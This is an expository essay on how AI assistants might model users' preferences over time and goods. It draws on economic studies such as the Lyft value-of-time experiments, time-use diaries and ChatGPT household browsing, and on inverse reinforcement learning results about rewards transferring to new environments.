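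McFadden summarises findings from cognitive science on the limits of attention. People can process images and sounds only at a limited rate, which varies from person to person, and complex images take longer. The limits on seeing and hearing are relatively independent. People can hardly perform two tasks at once, and McFadden concludes that true multitasking is impossible, although some people switch between tasks better than others.

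That conclusion sounds too strong to anyone who has ironed a shirt while listening to the radio. It is more plausible for tasks that each require decisions. Background activities need so little attention, or need it so rarely, that people can combine them with something else. A crude way to model this is to give each activity $j$ a share $s_j$ of a person's attention and to require, at every moment,

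$$\sum_j s_j \le 1$$

where the sum covers everything she is doing at that moment. Suppose ironing takes 30% of Ana's attention, a podcast takes 50% and a phone call to her bank takes 80%. She can iron and listen, and get two hours of activity out of one hour on the clock. She can't follow the podcast while arguing with the bank. A better model would have separate limits for eyes and ears, because a driver can listen to an audiobook but had better not read one.

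If activities can overlap, the hours people spend on them can add up to more than 168 a week. Most of the models above, including Jara-Díaz's, rule this out by assuming that activities happen one at a time. Overlap also weakens Steedman's conclusion a little, since Ana can listen to more podcasts without doing less ironing. But people can overlap activities only so much, and mostly when the activities don't need much thought.

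Attention can limit an activity more than time does when someone is tired, when small demands keep interrupting her, or when she is doing something that takes little effort but can't be left. A father minding a toddler may have three uneventful hours and still not manage a chapter of a difficult book. One could test which limit matters by changing each separately. If a student would watch more lectures after a good night's sleep but not after being given another free evening, she is limited by attention. Sleep itself is limited by time, since it takes a third of the day and almost no attention.

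A preference model that left out attention would attribute the father's unread book to a dislike of reading. But attention is harder to model than time, because it has no agreed unit and clocks can't measure it.

Some effects of attention appear in DeSerpa's formula anyway. A commuter who can work or read on the way gets more out of an hour of travel, so she gains less by saving it. A driver who would pay \$35 to avoid an hour at the wheel might pay only \$20 to avoid an hour in the passenger seat, even if the distance, speed and traffic were the same.

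### What riders pay to save a minute

Economists estimate the value of time from choices in which people can pay to save it. But faster options usually differ from slower ones in other ways too. Someone who takes a taxi instead of the bus may be paying for the seat rather than the time saved.

Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Time in the United States*, avoided this problem with two experiments at Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, in 2015–16 and 2017. Lyft randomly varied the price and estimated wait that customers saw in the app before deciding whether to order a ride. Some customers got the normal wait, and others had to wait at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds longer. The experiments covered 13 cities, 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million sessions in the app.

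Lyft orders fell by about 0.4% when the wait was 10% longer and by about 6% when the price was 10% higher, so a 1% longer wait reduced orders as much as a price increase of about 0.07%. According to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*, the average wait was 3.08 minutes and the average price was \$13.83. One per cent of that wait is just under two seconds, and 0.07% of that price is about one cent. This works out to between \$19 and \$20 per hour of waiting, and the average in the full analysis is \$19.38.

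That is about 75% of the mean after-tax wage in those cities, and about equal to the median. It is well above the US government's rule of thumb for transport projects, which valued time at no more than \$14.20 an hour. Becker's estimate for commuters was much lower, and also below average earnings.

The value of time varied around this average. It was 50% higher in the morning and afternoon rush hours than at other times, 20% higher in city centres than in suburbs and 10% higher on weekdays than at weekends. The evidence for these differences is weaker than for the average because Lyft didn't decide at random who travelled when, and people who order cars at eight in the morning may differ from those who order them at midnight. But Lyft did set the length of the extra wait at random, and a minute off a long wait was worth more than a minute off a short one, which a model with a single hourly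 rate can't capture.

In DeSerpa's terms, \$19.38 is the value of saving an hour of waiting for a car, not the value of an hour as a resource. If the unpleasantness of waiting accounts for \$4 of that, the hour itself is worth only \$15.38 to riders. Goldszmidt and colleagues note that some customers could read their email while they waited, so the figure may be too low for worse situations, such as sitting in gridlock. They still assume that people value a minute of waiting the same as a minute in the car, and they offer the result as a general value of time. They acknowledge that no experiment has tested this assumption. It is doubtful, because people can do quite different things while waiting on a sofa and while sitting in traffic. An assistant could reasonably use the Lyft figure to choose between two taxis, but shouldn't use it to price an evening at home.

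### Asking a language model what an hour is worth

An assistant could also let a language model guess what a user's time is worth. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, tested how well GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, reproduces human values. They took a list of 13 imaginary car journeys from a 2001 survey of drivers. The journeys differed in cost, in time and in whether there were trucks on the road. They told GPT-4o to answer as a person with a particular wage, sex, age, education and reason for travelling, and to rank the journeys from best to worst. They collected 60 rankings for each combination and fitted a utility function to them:

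$$U = \beta_{cost}\,\text{cost} + \beta_{time}\,\text{time} + \beta_{truck}\,\text{truck} + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random variation. The ratio $\beta_{time}/\beta_{cost}$ is the value of travel time, meaning the extra cost that would be as bad as one more unit of travel time.

With the survey's original prices, GPT-4o's rankings implied that an hour was worth \$7.92 on average. The human estimates, adjusted for inflation, ranged from \$6.02 to \$10.56. GPT-4o also put a lower value on time for leisure trips than for business trips, as people do. Yan and colleagues conclude that it behaves very similarly to humans.

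When Yan and colleagues repeated the exercise with higher prices and the same travel times, GPT-4o's value of time rose with the prices. For a woman in her twenties with a degree, a wage of \$25 an hour and a business trip to make, their fitted equations imply about \$8 an hour with the cheapest price list and about \$43 with the most expensive. They point out that human answers also rise when the options are more expensive, so this isn't necessarily a failure of imitation. But \$7.92 is GPT-4o's response to one list of prices and can't serve as a general estimate of what an hour is worth. The human figures from that survey are themselves lower than most.

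GPT-4o also responded too little to income. When the wage in the prompt rose from \$15 to \$50 an hour, the value of time rose only from \$6.74 to \$8.77. Across all the price lists, a 10% higher wage raised the value of time by less than 3%, well below what studies of people find. The study tested only this model, and much more capable models have appeared since, which may err by a different amount.

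In the human survey, people valued an hour of travel time at 14% to 26% of their hourly income. For someone who earns \$15 an hour, that would be \$2.10 to \$3.90, well below GPT-4o's \$6.74. An assistant with GPT-4o's values would pay a \$1 toll to save that person twelve minutes, which works out at \$5 an hour, even though they would rather keep the dollar.

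## When a goods model is enough and when it misleads

Estimates of what an hour is worth vary so much that a designer may wonder whether a preference model needs hours at all. For many purposes it doesn't. In their 1975 critique of Becker's theory, Pollak and Wachter pointed out that any utility function over activities implies one over goods. Let $Z$ be a set of activities, $U(Z)$ a household's utility from them and $X$ a basket of goods. The basket is worth as much as the best activities the household could get out of it:

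$$V(X) = \max_Z \{\,U(Z) : X \text{ can produce } Z\,\}$$

For example, a chicken, some potatoes and an onion have the value of a roast dinner, or of soup if the household prefers soup. As long as the household's technology and free hours stay the same, $V$ predicts exactly the same purchases as $U$, without any reference to meals. It also predicts how those purchases respond to prices and income, because neither appears in $V$.

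Goods are also easier to define than activities. A shop and its customers have to agree on what counts as a chicken. Pollak (1999) observes in *Notes on time use* that nothing similar settles what counts as an activity, so researchers largely make up the categories themselves. Coffee with a colleague could be classed as eating, work or socialising.

Someone deciding how many chickens to stock next week therefore has little reason to study cooking. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist Jacob Marschak, who in 1953 advocated solving well-posed problems with as few assumptions as possible. By that standard, a goods model is the right tool for much of retail.

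Pollak and Wachter also noted the drawback that $V$ mixes tastes with technology. The chicken's value depends on how much the household likes roast dinners and on whether anyone there can roast a chicken. If the oven breaks, $V$ changes even though the household's tastes have not.

### One book and five films

Marta has 20 free hours a week and plenty of money. Books and films cost \$10 each. A book takes her 10 hours and a film takes 2. Her utility is

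$$U = \ln b + \ln f$$

where $b$ and $f$ are the numbers of books and films she finishes, and half a book counts as half. The equal weights mean that she does best by giving each activity half her time. She finishes one book and five films a week and spends \$60.

Suppose a modeller sees only her receipts and assumes that the \$60 is her budget. She spends five times as much on films as on books, so the modeller fits $\ln b + 5 \ln f$ and concludes that she has a strong taste for films. The formula reproduces her purchases perfectly, but if her budget doubles to \$120, it predicts that she will buy two books and ten films, which would take her 40 hours.

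Pollak and Wachter's $V$ avoids this mistake. Under $V$, two books and ten films are worth no more to Marta than one book and five films, because she can't finish the rest. A shop could discover this from receipts alone, by noticing that she buys nothing extra after a pay rise. So the wrong prediction about the doubled budget comes from a careless goods model, and a better one would fix it.

Changes in how long things take are a more serious problem. Suppose Marta gets a reading aid that explains difficult passages and halves her reading time, and she enjoys the books just as much. She now finishes two books and five films a week and spends \$70. Prices haven't changed, and money never limited what she bought. She now buys a second book every week, though it used to be worth nothing to her. A modeller who describes her only by the goods she wants has to conclude that her tastes changed. In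 the fitted formula, the weight on films falls from five times the weight on books to two and a half times.

If the modeller refits the formula to the new receipts, it will predict next week's purchases well. That is enough if the technology rarely changes and predicting purchases is the only aim. But the modeller can refit only after the change, so refitting can't help Marta decide whether to get the reading aid or a faster way of doing something else. Refitting also replaces one utility function with another, which leaves no common scale for comparing her life before and after. In the activity model, her utility function stays the same and its value rises from $\ln 5$ to $\ln 10$.

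Differences between people cause the same problem, as with the beginner cook who orders in. A man with dyslexia might have Marta's tastes and free hours but need 20 hours to read a book, and a recommender based on his purchases would show him films. If an audiobook took him eight hours, he could finish one and a quarter a week, and a recommender that accounted for how slowly he reads could suggest audiobooks.

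Household technology can also change when people move in or out, for example when a man separates from a wife who did all the cooking. Pollak notes that economists have mostly ignored what each member of a couple could produce alone, even though people need to know this to decide whether to leave.

### When the model's own advice changes the technology

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about the large statistical models that governments used to evaluate economic policy. The models could forecast well while policy stayed the same. But people had based their spending and investment on the old policy, so a new policy would alter the patterns that the models held fixed. Lucas concluded that forecasting well did not show that a model could compare policies. His criticism pushed economists towards models with explicit descriptions of tastes and technology, which they hoped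 would not change with policy.

A shop's goods model may not run into this problem for years, because most people rarely replace their ovens. An AI assistant runs into it whenever it is useful, because helping someone do a task faster changes the technology, an effect that the study of ChatGPT in American households estimated on a large scale. A woman might once have written one letter of complaint a year because each took her an evening. Now her assistant drafts them in a minute, and she sends ten. If developers train its preference model on what she does, the assistant may treat complaining as something she enjoys and keep offering her new opportunities to do it. Unlike Lucas's forecasters, the developers know the day the assistant began to help, but they can use that date only if the model can represent a change in technology.

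Economists have since worked out which predictions are safe for choices that affect people's later options. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) starts from the fact that many different descriptions of people's payoffs can explain the same choices. These descriptions all give the same prediction of what people would do if someone added a known amount to an option's payoff or took an option away. They generally give different predictions of what people would do if the consequences of actions changed.

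Their study of American farmland shows how serious this problem can be. Landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model had set some of the switching costs to zero for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and her coauthors instead used land prices to estimate those costs, and could reject the assumption that they were zero. The two models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting rise in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in replanting costs, such as a fertiliser tax would cause. Checking only the crop-returns prediction would not have revealed this difference.

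### Rewards that fail when the walls move

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, faces a similar problem. An environment's dynamics are the rules for what follows from each action, which for Marta would include how long a book takes. Researchers want to know whether a reward learned under one set of dynamics still leads to good behaviour under another.

Suppose a man walks home every day by turning left at the bakery. A reward for being at home explains his walk, and so does a reward for turning left there. If the council closes the road on the left, he will still turn into it if his reward is for turning left.

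The standard description of this ambiguity is called potential shaping:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the present situation, $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the situation that follows and $\gamma$ is a discount on future rewards. The function $\Phi$ gives every situation an arbitrary score. The walker gains a situation's discounted score when he enters it and loses it when he leaves. Over a long journey everything cancels except the score of the starting point, so the best route stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for the usual model of slightly random behaviour, that data from one fixed environment cannot remove this ambiguity.

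A shaped reward does no harm until the dynamics change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains that it can then fail if it scores actions regardless of where they lead. The bonus for turning left is based on the fact that left used to lead home, just as the value that $V$ gives to a second book is based on Marta's reading speed.

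Fu and his coauthors tested this in a simulated maze, where a moving point had to go round a wall on the left to reach its goal. They then shifted the wall so that the way round was on the right. When trained on rewards that depended on its actions, the point learned to repeat its old path, which the wall now blocked. It reached the goal when trained with their method on a reward that depended only on the state, such as its position. They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With their state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forwards on the other two legs and scored 130, while a copy of the old movements scored −59. Training on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward transferred, but far from perfectly.

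Scoring states alone cut the score on a running task from 1,840 to 892 when nothing about the environment changed, although it made much less difference on three other tasks. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the true reward depends only on states, but people often care about what they do as well as the result. A state-only reward can put a value on having eaten but not on cooking, unless the designer counts standing at the stove as a state.

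Other results in this field support the defenders of goods models. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity about the reward is mostly harmless if the system acts in the environment the data came from. The rewards that fit the data then lead to the same behaviour, just as $U$ and $V$ predict the same purchases while technology stays fixed.

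But Skalse and his coauthors also proved that wherever a new environment's dynamics differ from the old one's, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can imply any value at all for an action in the new environment. Suppose a woman goes to outdoor concerts in a town where it rains half the time, and her choices imply that a concert is worth 5 to her on average. She may value a dry concert at 10 and a wet one at 0, or the other way round. We can't tell which from anything she does in that town. If she moves somewhere that is dry 90% of the time, a concert is worth 9 to her in the first case and 1 in the second.

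This is a worst case. It applies to rewards that depend on what happens after the action, and a sensible designer would assume that people prefer to stay dry. The size of the change matters too. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single environment still works after small changes to that environment. A goods model should likewise still work when a reading aid saves Marta ten minutes a book.

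### An activity model needs facts that nobody has recorded

The case against the goods model has so far relied on knowing that a book takes Marta ten hours to read. A bookshop has only a record of the sale, which doesn't show whether she read the book in a weekend or not at all.

If we don't know the technology, many combinations of tastes and technology fit the same receipts. Jonas, for example, has 12 free hours a week and reads a book in two hours. He gives films five times the weight of books, so his utility is $\ln b + 5\ln f$. He spends two hours reading and ten watching films, so he buys one book and five films, as Marta does. The modeller who inferred a strong taste for films from Marta's receipts was wrong about her but would have been right about Jonas.

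| | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 book, 5 films | 1 book, 5 films |
| Reading time halves | 2 books, 5 films | 2 books, 5 films |
| Ten more free hours | 1.5 books, 7.5 films | 1.8 books, 9.2 films |
| Only \$30 to spend | 1.5 books, 1.5 films | 0.5 books, 2.5 films |

Jonas's purchases match Marta's even after the reading aid arrives. An activity modeller who mistook one for the other would predict the reading aid's effect correctly, but for the wrong reasons, and would get the effect of a pay cut badly wrong. Including time in a model separates tastes from technology only if the modeller has evidence, besides purchases, of how much time things take.

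Hours alone aren't enough either. Pollak argues that estimating a household's technology requires data on all the inputs and outputs. Suppose we want to know how much a child's reading improves when a parent reads to the child for an extra hour a week. Parents who read more may also talk more at dinner. If they do, and talking helps too but nobody records it, we will overestimate the effect of reading. We also need to measure the output, for example with a reading test. Pollak thinks this limits the method to narrow results, because a broad one like "child quality" is unlikely to be measurable. It's also hard to think of a test for what an evening with friends produces.

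Pollak and Wachter saw that activity modellers could make the same mistake as goods modellers. When nobody can observe the output, a "production function" for good company or prestige is a relabelled utility function, and the modeller reports facts about taste as if they were facts about technology. An assistant would make this mistake if it recorded "this user gets little enjoyment per hour from parties" as a fact about his skill at parties, when he may just not like them.

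### Prices that depend on taste

Full prices, the main attraction of Becker's theory, are also less reliable than they seem. An activity has a stable price only if the household's technology has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the goods and hours doubles the output. Cooking often doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a stew takes an hour to make whether it serves one or four, the ingredients cost \$4 a portion and an hour is worth \$20. One portion costs \$24, but four cost \$36, or \$9 each. Someone who loves stew makes a large pot and pays the lower price. An economist who saw her eating a lot of cheap stew might conclude that the low price led her to eat so much, when in fact her love of stew led her to make large pots, which lowered the price.

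Joint production, where one stretch of time yields several benefits at once, is an even more common problem. In Pollak's example, a person cooks a meal and cleans the house. If she doesn't mind which task she is doing, the tasks have two outputs, a meal and a clean house. If she prefers one task to the other, they have four, because time spent cooking and time spent cleaning also matter to her. Two people with the same kitchen, skill and liking for meals and clean floors will then divide their time differently if they prefer different tasks.

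This affects the comparison between cooking dinner and having it delivered. At \$30 an hour, the home-cooked dinner had a full price of \$57 and the delivered one cost \$50. If a woman would pay \$10 for the pleasure of an hour's cooking, the home-cooked dinner effectively costs her \$47 and she should cook. Her neighbour, who has the same wage and recipe but doesn't enjoy cooking, should order in. Pollak and Wachter warned that such differences in price are "a reflection of differences in tastes, not differences in opportunities". An economist who used the prices to explain why the two women behave differently would only be restating that their tastes differ. Pollak adds that these prices are prominent in Becker's theory but have played an insignificant role in empirical work.

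Joint production is common wherever people spend their own time, since few people are indifferent to what they do all day. This is a strong objection to giving every activity a price, but a weaker one to the activity model itself. A designer can put both the meal and the hour of cooking in the utility function, list the combinations of results that the person could achieve, and have a computer search for the best one without needing a price for dinner. However, this procedure gives up the simplicity that made full prices appealing, and it adds another taste to estimate for every activity.

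### Telling taste from technology

Some facts about technology are easy to get. Films have running times, recipes give cooking times, and navigation apps predict journey times. An e-reader can record how long its owner spends on a chapter. A diary showing ten hours of reading a week would be enough to identify Marta, since Jonas reads for only two hours. Pollak would still want to know what she got out of those ten hours, but that number is most of what a model needs for a choice between books and films.

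Without a diary, a modeller can look for weeks when the limits on money or time changed. If Marta and Jonas each had only \$30, they would run out of money before time, and their receipts would show their different tastes. Extra free hours would also reveal the difference, though less clearly. The reading aid wouldn't reveal it at all, however much they both like it.

Inverse reinforcement learning supports the idea of watching the same person under different conditions. In theory, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments is enough to remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which two environments pass the mathematical test for being different but don't differ enough to be useful with limited data. Someone wants to be in one of two places, but in both environments her actions have almost no effect on where she ends up. Her behaviour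 is therefore close to random, and a reward for being in the other place fits it almost as well. In a third environment, where her actions do matter, following that reward would take her to the wrong place.

Liu and Lin (2026) write in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that "Identified is not the same as measured". They study firms whose profits depend on what their rivals do. To learn how American Airlines' payoffs depend on Southwest's presence, a researcher needs to see American both with and without Southwest, but Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 cases they examined. Even the best-measured effect of its presence had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of behaviour in the data. They also calculate that, in the simplest case, a tenth as much variation requires about a hundred times as much data. If a user's free time varies by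 only an hour from week to week, learning her tastes could therefore take a very long time.

Choosing the conditions well can make up for some of this. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick the environment in which it next watches an expert. Their algorithm first tries each environment, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward. But an assistant can't reasonably cut Marta's income to see what she reads, the way a laboratory can change the friction under a robot. Its designers would have to rely on changes that happen anyway, such as holidays, pay rises and broken ovens, or ask her what she would do.

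A larger problem with applying these results to households is that they generally assume the researcher knows the dynamics of each environment, or can estimate them from the data, and only has to infer the reward. With a shopper, the researcher also doesn't know the technology that turns goods and time into activities, so direct measurements of time are more valuable than another thousand receipts.

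When measurements are missing, a model can give a range instead of a single answer. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2026) compute every prediction consistent with both the data and a few mild assumptions. They applied this method to an earlier finding that subsidizing the cost of starting to export gave worse returns than other export subsidies. The finding held under some weaker assumptions, but it depended on assuming that what a firm recovers when it stops exporting never varies with its circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidies for starting to export could have given the best returns.

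The same method works for one book and five films. Suppose a modeller keeps the logarithmic formula and knows that films last two hours and that a book takes the buyer between two and ten hours. With ten more free hours, the buyer would finish between 1.5 and 1.8 books and between 7.5 and 9.2 films, which is precise enough for most purposes. But with only \$30 to spend, the range for books is 0.5 to 1.5. A designer who needs to predict the effect of the pay cut should find out how fast the person reads.

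## What time diaries reveal that spending records miss

The simplest way to learn how long things take people is to ask them to record everything they did in a day, with start and end times. Several governments run surveys that collect these records, called time diaries.

### How a day becomes a list of codes

The American Time Use Survey interviews people aged 15 and over by telephone. Respondents go through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. the next morning, describing what they did and how long it took. For most activities, they also say where they were and who was with them. A diary of Ana's evening would therefore include her friend, who doesn't appear on the receipts for the film and the takeaway.

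Coders then give each activity a six-digit number. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Google's AI products, gives the example of cleaning a kitchen, which falls under household activities (02), then housework (0201), then interior cleaning (020101). Some of the rules affect what preferences one might infer from the results. In the published figures, for example, travel counts towards the activity it serves, so an hour in traffic on the way to a football match counts as an hour of leisure and sports.

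The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (June 2026) reports results for 2025 from about 6,100 interviews. Americans averaged 5.2 hours a day of leisure and sports, half of it watching television, and about 2 hours of household activities such as cooking, cleaning and paperwork. They spent 35 minutes a day socialising, down from 41 in 2015, and 37 minutes on games and leisure use of computers, up from 25. Spending records would hardly show either change, because talking to a friend and most social media are free.

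On an average day in 2025, 30% of people socialised, and those who did averaged nearly two hours. Because each respondent describes only one day, we can't tell from the survey whether the same 30% see their friends every day or everybody does so three days in ten. The difference matters a lot for a system that serves one person, even though it doesn't affect the national average. The activity weights that Qi and colleagues fitted to these diaries describe kinds of people rather than any individual's habits.

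The survey also records only the main activity at any moment. If a respondent was doing two things and can't say which was the main one, the interviewer writes down the one she mentioned first. If Ana listens to a podcast while ironing, the podcast isn't recorded. The one exception is looking after children under 13, which interviewers ask about separately. Adults who lived with a child that young had one in their care for 5.1 hours a day while doing something else, most often a leisure activity. Without the extra question, a father who watched television while minding a toddler would be recorded only as watching television.

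The 2025 figures also lack diaries for the 43 days from 30 September to 11 November, because the federal government shutdown stopped all interviewing from 1 October to 12 November. The Bureau gave extra weight to diaries from the rest of the quarter, so late November and December stand in for October. The Bureau says the survey has historically shown little seasonal variation, but that it can't quantify the effect of the missing weeks.

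Finally, the diaries don't record what people spent. Researchers who want both hours and money usually have to match people in a time survey with similar people in a spending survey. Hawkins and Nurul Habib describe the compromises this involves. Time surveys usually cover one person per household, while spending surveys cover the whole household, so some researchers study only people who live alone, and others assume that everyone in a household spends their time the same way.

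### Smaller food bills and more time in the kitchen

People spend less on food after they retire. This puzzled economists, because most people know roughly when they will retire, and standard theory predicts that they will save enough to keep their standard of living steady. Some economists concluded that households plan badly, and others that people get bad news about their finances around retirement. Both explanations assume that a smaller food bill means a worse diet.

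Aguiar and Hurst tested that assumption in *Consumption versus Expenditure* (2005). For food, they used US Department of Agriculture surveys from 1989–91 and 1994–96. Interviewers visited people at home with measuring cups and rulers and recorded everything each person had eaten on two or three days. For time, they used minute-by-minute diaries from a separate survey of 9,386 people, which the Environmental Protection Agency had commissioned to estimate exposure to pollution.

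According to the working-paper version, *Consumption vs. Expenditure* (2004), food spending falls by 17% at retirement, while time spent shopping for and preparing food rises by 53%. Retired people consumed as many calories and as much protein, calcium and vitamins as similar people who had not retired. They ate out less, but almost all of the difference was in fast food. They were just as likely to buy brand-name products and didn't switch to fattier cuts of meat.

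Unemployed people's food spending was 19% lower, almost the same drop as for retired people. They also spent more time on shopping and cooking, though the increase was smaller. But their diets, unlike retired people's, got worse, by about as much as Aguiar and Hurst would expect if lifetime resources had fallen by 5% or 6%. Both groups have more free hours, but the unemployed have also lost income they were counting on. A goods model trained on grocery receipts would infer nearly the same drop in demand for both groups.

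Later research disputes the encouraging findings about retirement. Stephens and Toohey consistently find that retirement reduces food intake. Flamang, who tracked purchases around retirement, finds that paying lower prices for identical products explains at most 8.5% of the drop in spending. Most of the drop comes from buying less food and lower-quality food. Flamang also finds that spending on ingredients falls, whereas it should rise if retired people were replacing bought meals with home cooking.

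Aguiar and Hurst's food surveys interviewed different people in each round rather than following the same people into retirement, so other differences between retired people and everyone else could hide a decline in diet. Their comparison still shows why a food bill alone is poor evidence about diet. But an extra half-hour of cooking is also poor evidence that dinner is as good as before. To find out whether diets got worse, researchers need to know what people ate, which neither receipts nor time diaries record.

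### Paying for the internet in hours

Some goods cost little but take a lot of time to use. Goolsbee and Klenow (2006), in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*, point out that internet access accounted for about 0.2% of American consumer spending in 2004, while people spent around 10% of their leisure time online.

They wanted to know the internet's consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most people would give up for something and what they actually give up. Suppose a subscriber pays \$30 a month and spends 40 hours online, and an hour is worth \$15 to her. Her internet use costs \$30 in money but \$630 at its full price. If her demand curve is a straight line, her surplus is

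$$\text{surplus} = \frac{\text{spending}}{2\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which her use falls when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the full cost of \$630 gives a surplus of \$210 a month. An economist who applied the same elasticity to the \$30 would get only \$10.

The \$10 comes from using the wrong elasticity. The subscription is less than 5% of the full price, so raising it by a tenth would reduce her use by only about 0.7%. Her elasticity with respect to the subscription is therefore about 0.07, and using that in the formula with the \$30 gives \$210 again. As in Pollak and Wachter's argument about chickens and roast dinners, a model of spending alone can reach the right answer in principle, but such a small response to subscription prices is very hard to measure.

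Wages vary much more than subscription prices, and time makes up most of the full price of using the internet. Goolsbee and Klenow therefore estimated the elasticity from how much less time higher-paid subscribers spent online outside work. They estimated the surplus at around 2% of full income, or several thousand dollars per user, roughly ten times what a simple calculation from spending implies. The method assumes that wages measure the price of leisure time and that higher-paid people don't like the internet more or less for other reasons. I don't expect either assumption to hold exactly, but the gap between the two estimates is large enough that even substantial errors would not eliminate it.

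Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) later asked people how much money they would accept to go without free digital services. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* estimated that the median American in 2017 would have wanted about \$17,530 to give up search engines for a year, but only \$322 to give up social media. People don't spend fifty times as long searching as they spend on social media. Time spent can show that a free service matters, but it can be a very poor guide to which of two services matters more. For AI, Iscenko and colleagues cite an estimate by Nguyen and coauthors of about \$172 billion in consumer surplus at the start of 2026.

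### What households did after adopting ChatGPT

ChatGPT has a free version, so a household can change how it spends its evenings without changing its bills. Blank and colleagues used browsing records, a kind of partial diary that software on a home computer fills in automatically.

Comparing households that adopted ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who has just lost her job might start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more hours on job sites, but ChatGPT would not have caused those extra hours. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but is otherwise unrelated to later changes in browsing.

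The study used each household's browsing in 2021 as its instrument. A language model listed five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and judged which of them ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia scored five out of five and Netflix zero. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time that year spent on sites that scored four or five.

They then measured how 42,886 households changed between 2022 and 2024, comparing each with others in the same income band, age band and metropolitan area. For each one-unit increase in the logarithm of exposure, households were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew by about 2.9% more. If the additional adopters account for all of that extra leisure browsing, the effect on each of them is 0.029 divided by 0.019, or about 1.5 on a logarithmic scale. Because e^1.5 is about 4.5, they estimate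 that adopters did four and a half times as much leisure browsing.

The estimate divides one small number by another, which magnifies any error. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from 11% more leisure browsing to about eighteen times as much. The instrument would also fail if browsing in 2021 predicted later leisure for some other reason. For example, a student who spent 2021 on homework sites might have graduated by 2024 and have her evenings free. Blank and colleagues controlled for the broad kinds of sites each household used, and found no sign that the more exposed households were already changing differently in the year before ChatGPT's release. These checks make such explanations less likely, but they can't rule out changes that came after the release, such as a student graduating in 2023.

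Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and that households spent the time they saved on leisure. The first claim has some direct support, since 80% of browsing in the half-hours when people used ChatGPT was on productive sites. The second is less convincing, because time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, didn't fall, while total browsing rose to about three and a half times its previous level. The extra leisure minutes must have come from activities the records don't cover, such as phone use, television, housework or sleep, and a diary of the whole day could show which.

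### Turning minutes into productivity

The model that Blank and colleagues used to infer output starts from how browsing normally grows. People spend more time online when it rains, so local rainfall gave the researchers changes in total browsing that had nothing to do with ChatGPT. When total browsing rose by 1%, productive browsing rose by 0.93% and leisure browsing by 1.37%. Productive browsing therefore normally grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing. Since leisure browsing rose by 151 log points among adopters, productive browsing should have risen by about 102. In fact it rose by only 1. The model attributes the gap to productive tasks taking less time:

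$$(1-\eta)\ln(1+\delta) = 0.678 \times 1.512 - 0.011 \approx 1.01$$

Here $\delta$ is the proportional gain in efficiency, so a $\delta$ of 1 means people get twice as much done per minute. The number $\eta$ describes how slowly extra output loses its value to the household. People who become faster at their tasks spend less time on them if $\eta$ is below 1, and the same time as before if $\eta$ is exactly 1.

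The upper estimate of a 176% gain comes from raising $e$ to the power 1.01, which gives about 2.75. The lower estimate of 76% allows for ChatGPT also somewhat improving leisure browsing. Under other assumptions in the same table, the gain is as low as 1%.

But these percentages describe what Blank and colleagues call a "scaled" gain, which still includes the factor $1-\eta$. Under the middle assumption behind their preferred range, $\eta$ is about 0.84, so $1-\eta$ is about 0.16. Removing the factor turns the 76% gain into people working about 30 times as fast, and the 176% gain into about 500 times as fast. A chatbot doesn't speed up tasks like homework 500-fold, so either the estimated rise in leisure browsing is much too large or the model leaves out something important. A designer therefore shouldn't use the 76% to 176% range to estimate how much time an assistant saves. The finding that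 leisure browsing rose while productive browsing didn't is more credible than any productivity figure derived from it.

The records also leave out everything people do offline. If a household began planning meals with a chatbot and then spent longer cooking them, the records would show the change in browsing but not the extra cooking time.

### Time savings that output figures miss

Workers can also take the benefit of AI as saved time. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the hours each task took and, separately, had workers rate their current output on a scale where their output before AI was 100. Among the 37% who had used AI for work in the previous week, working time fell by 3.8% on average.

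The amount of time those workers saved had almost no correlation with their reported increases in output (0.008), which suggests that they didn't use the saved time to produce more. Instead, the share of time at work that users spent on breaks and other leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output. An employer who looked only at output would see little benefit, although many workers were having an easier day.

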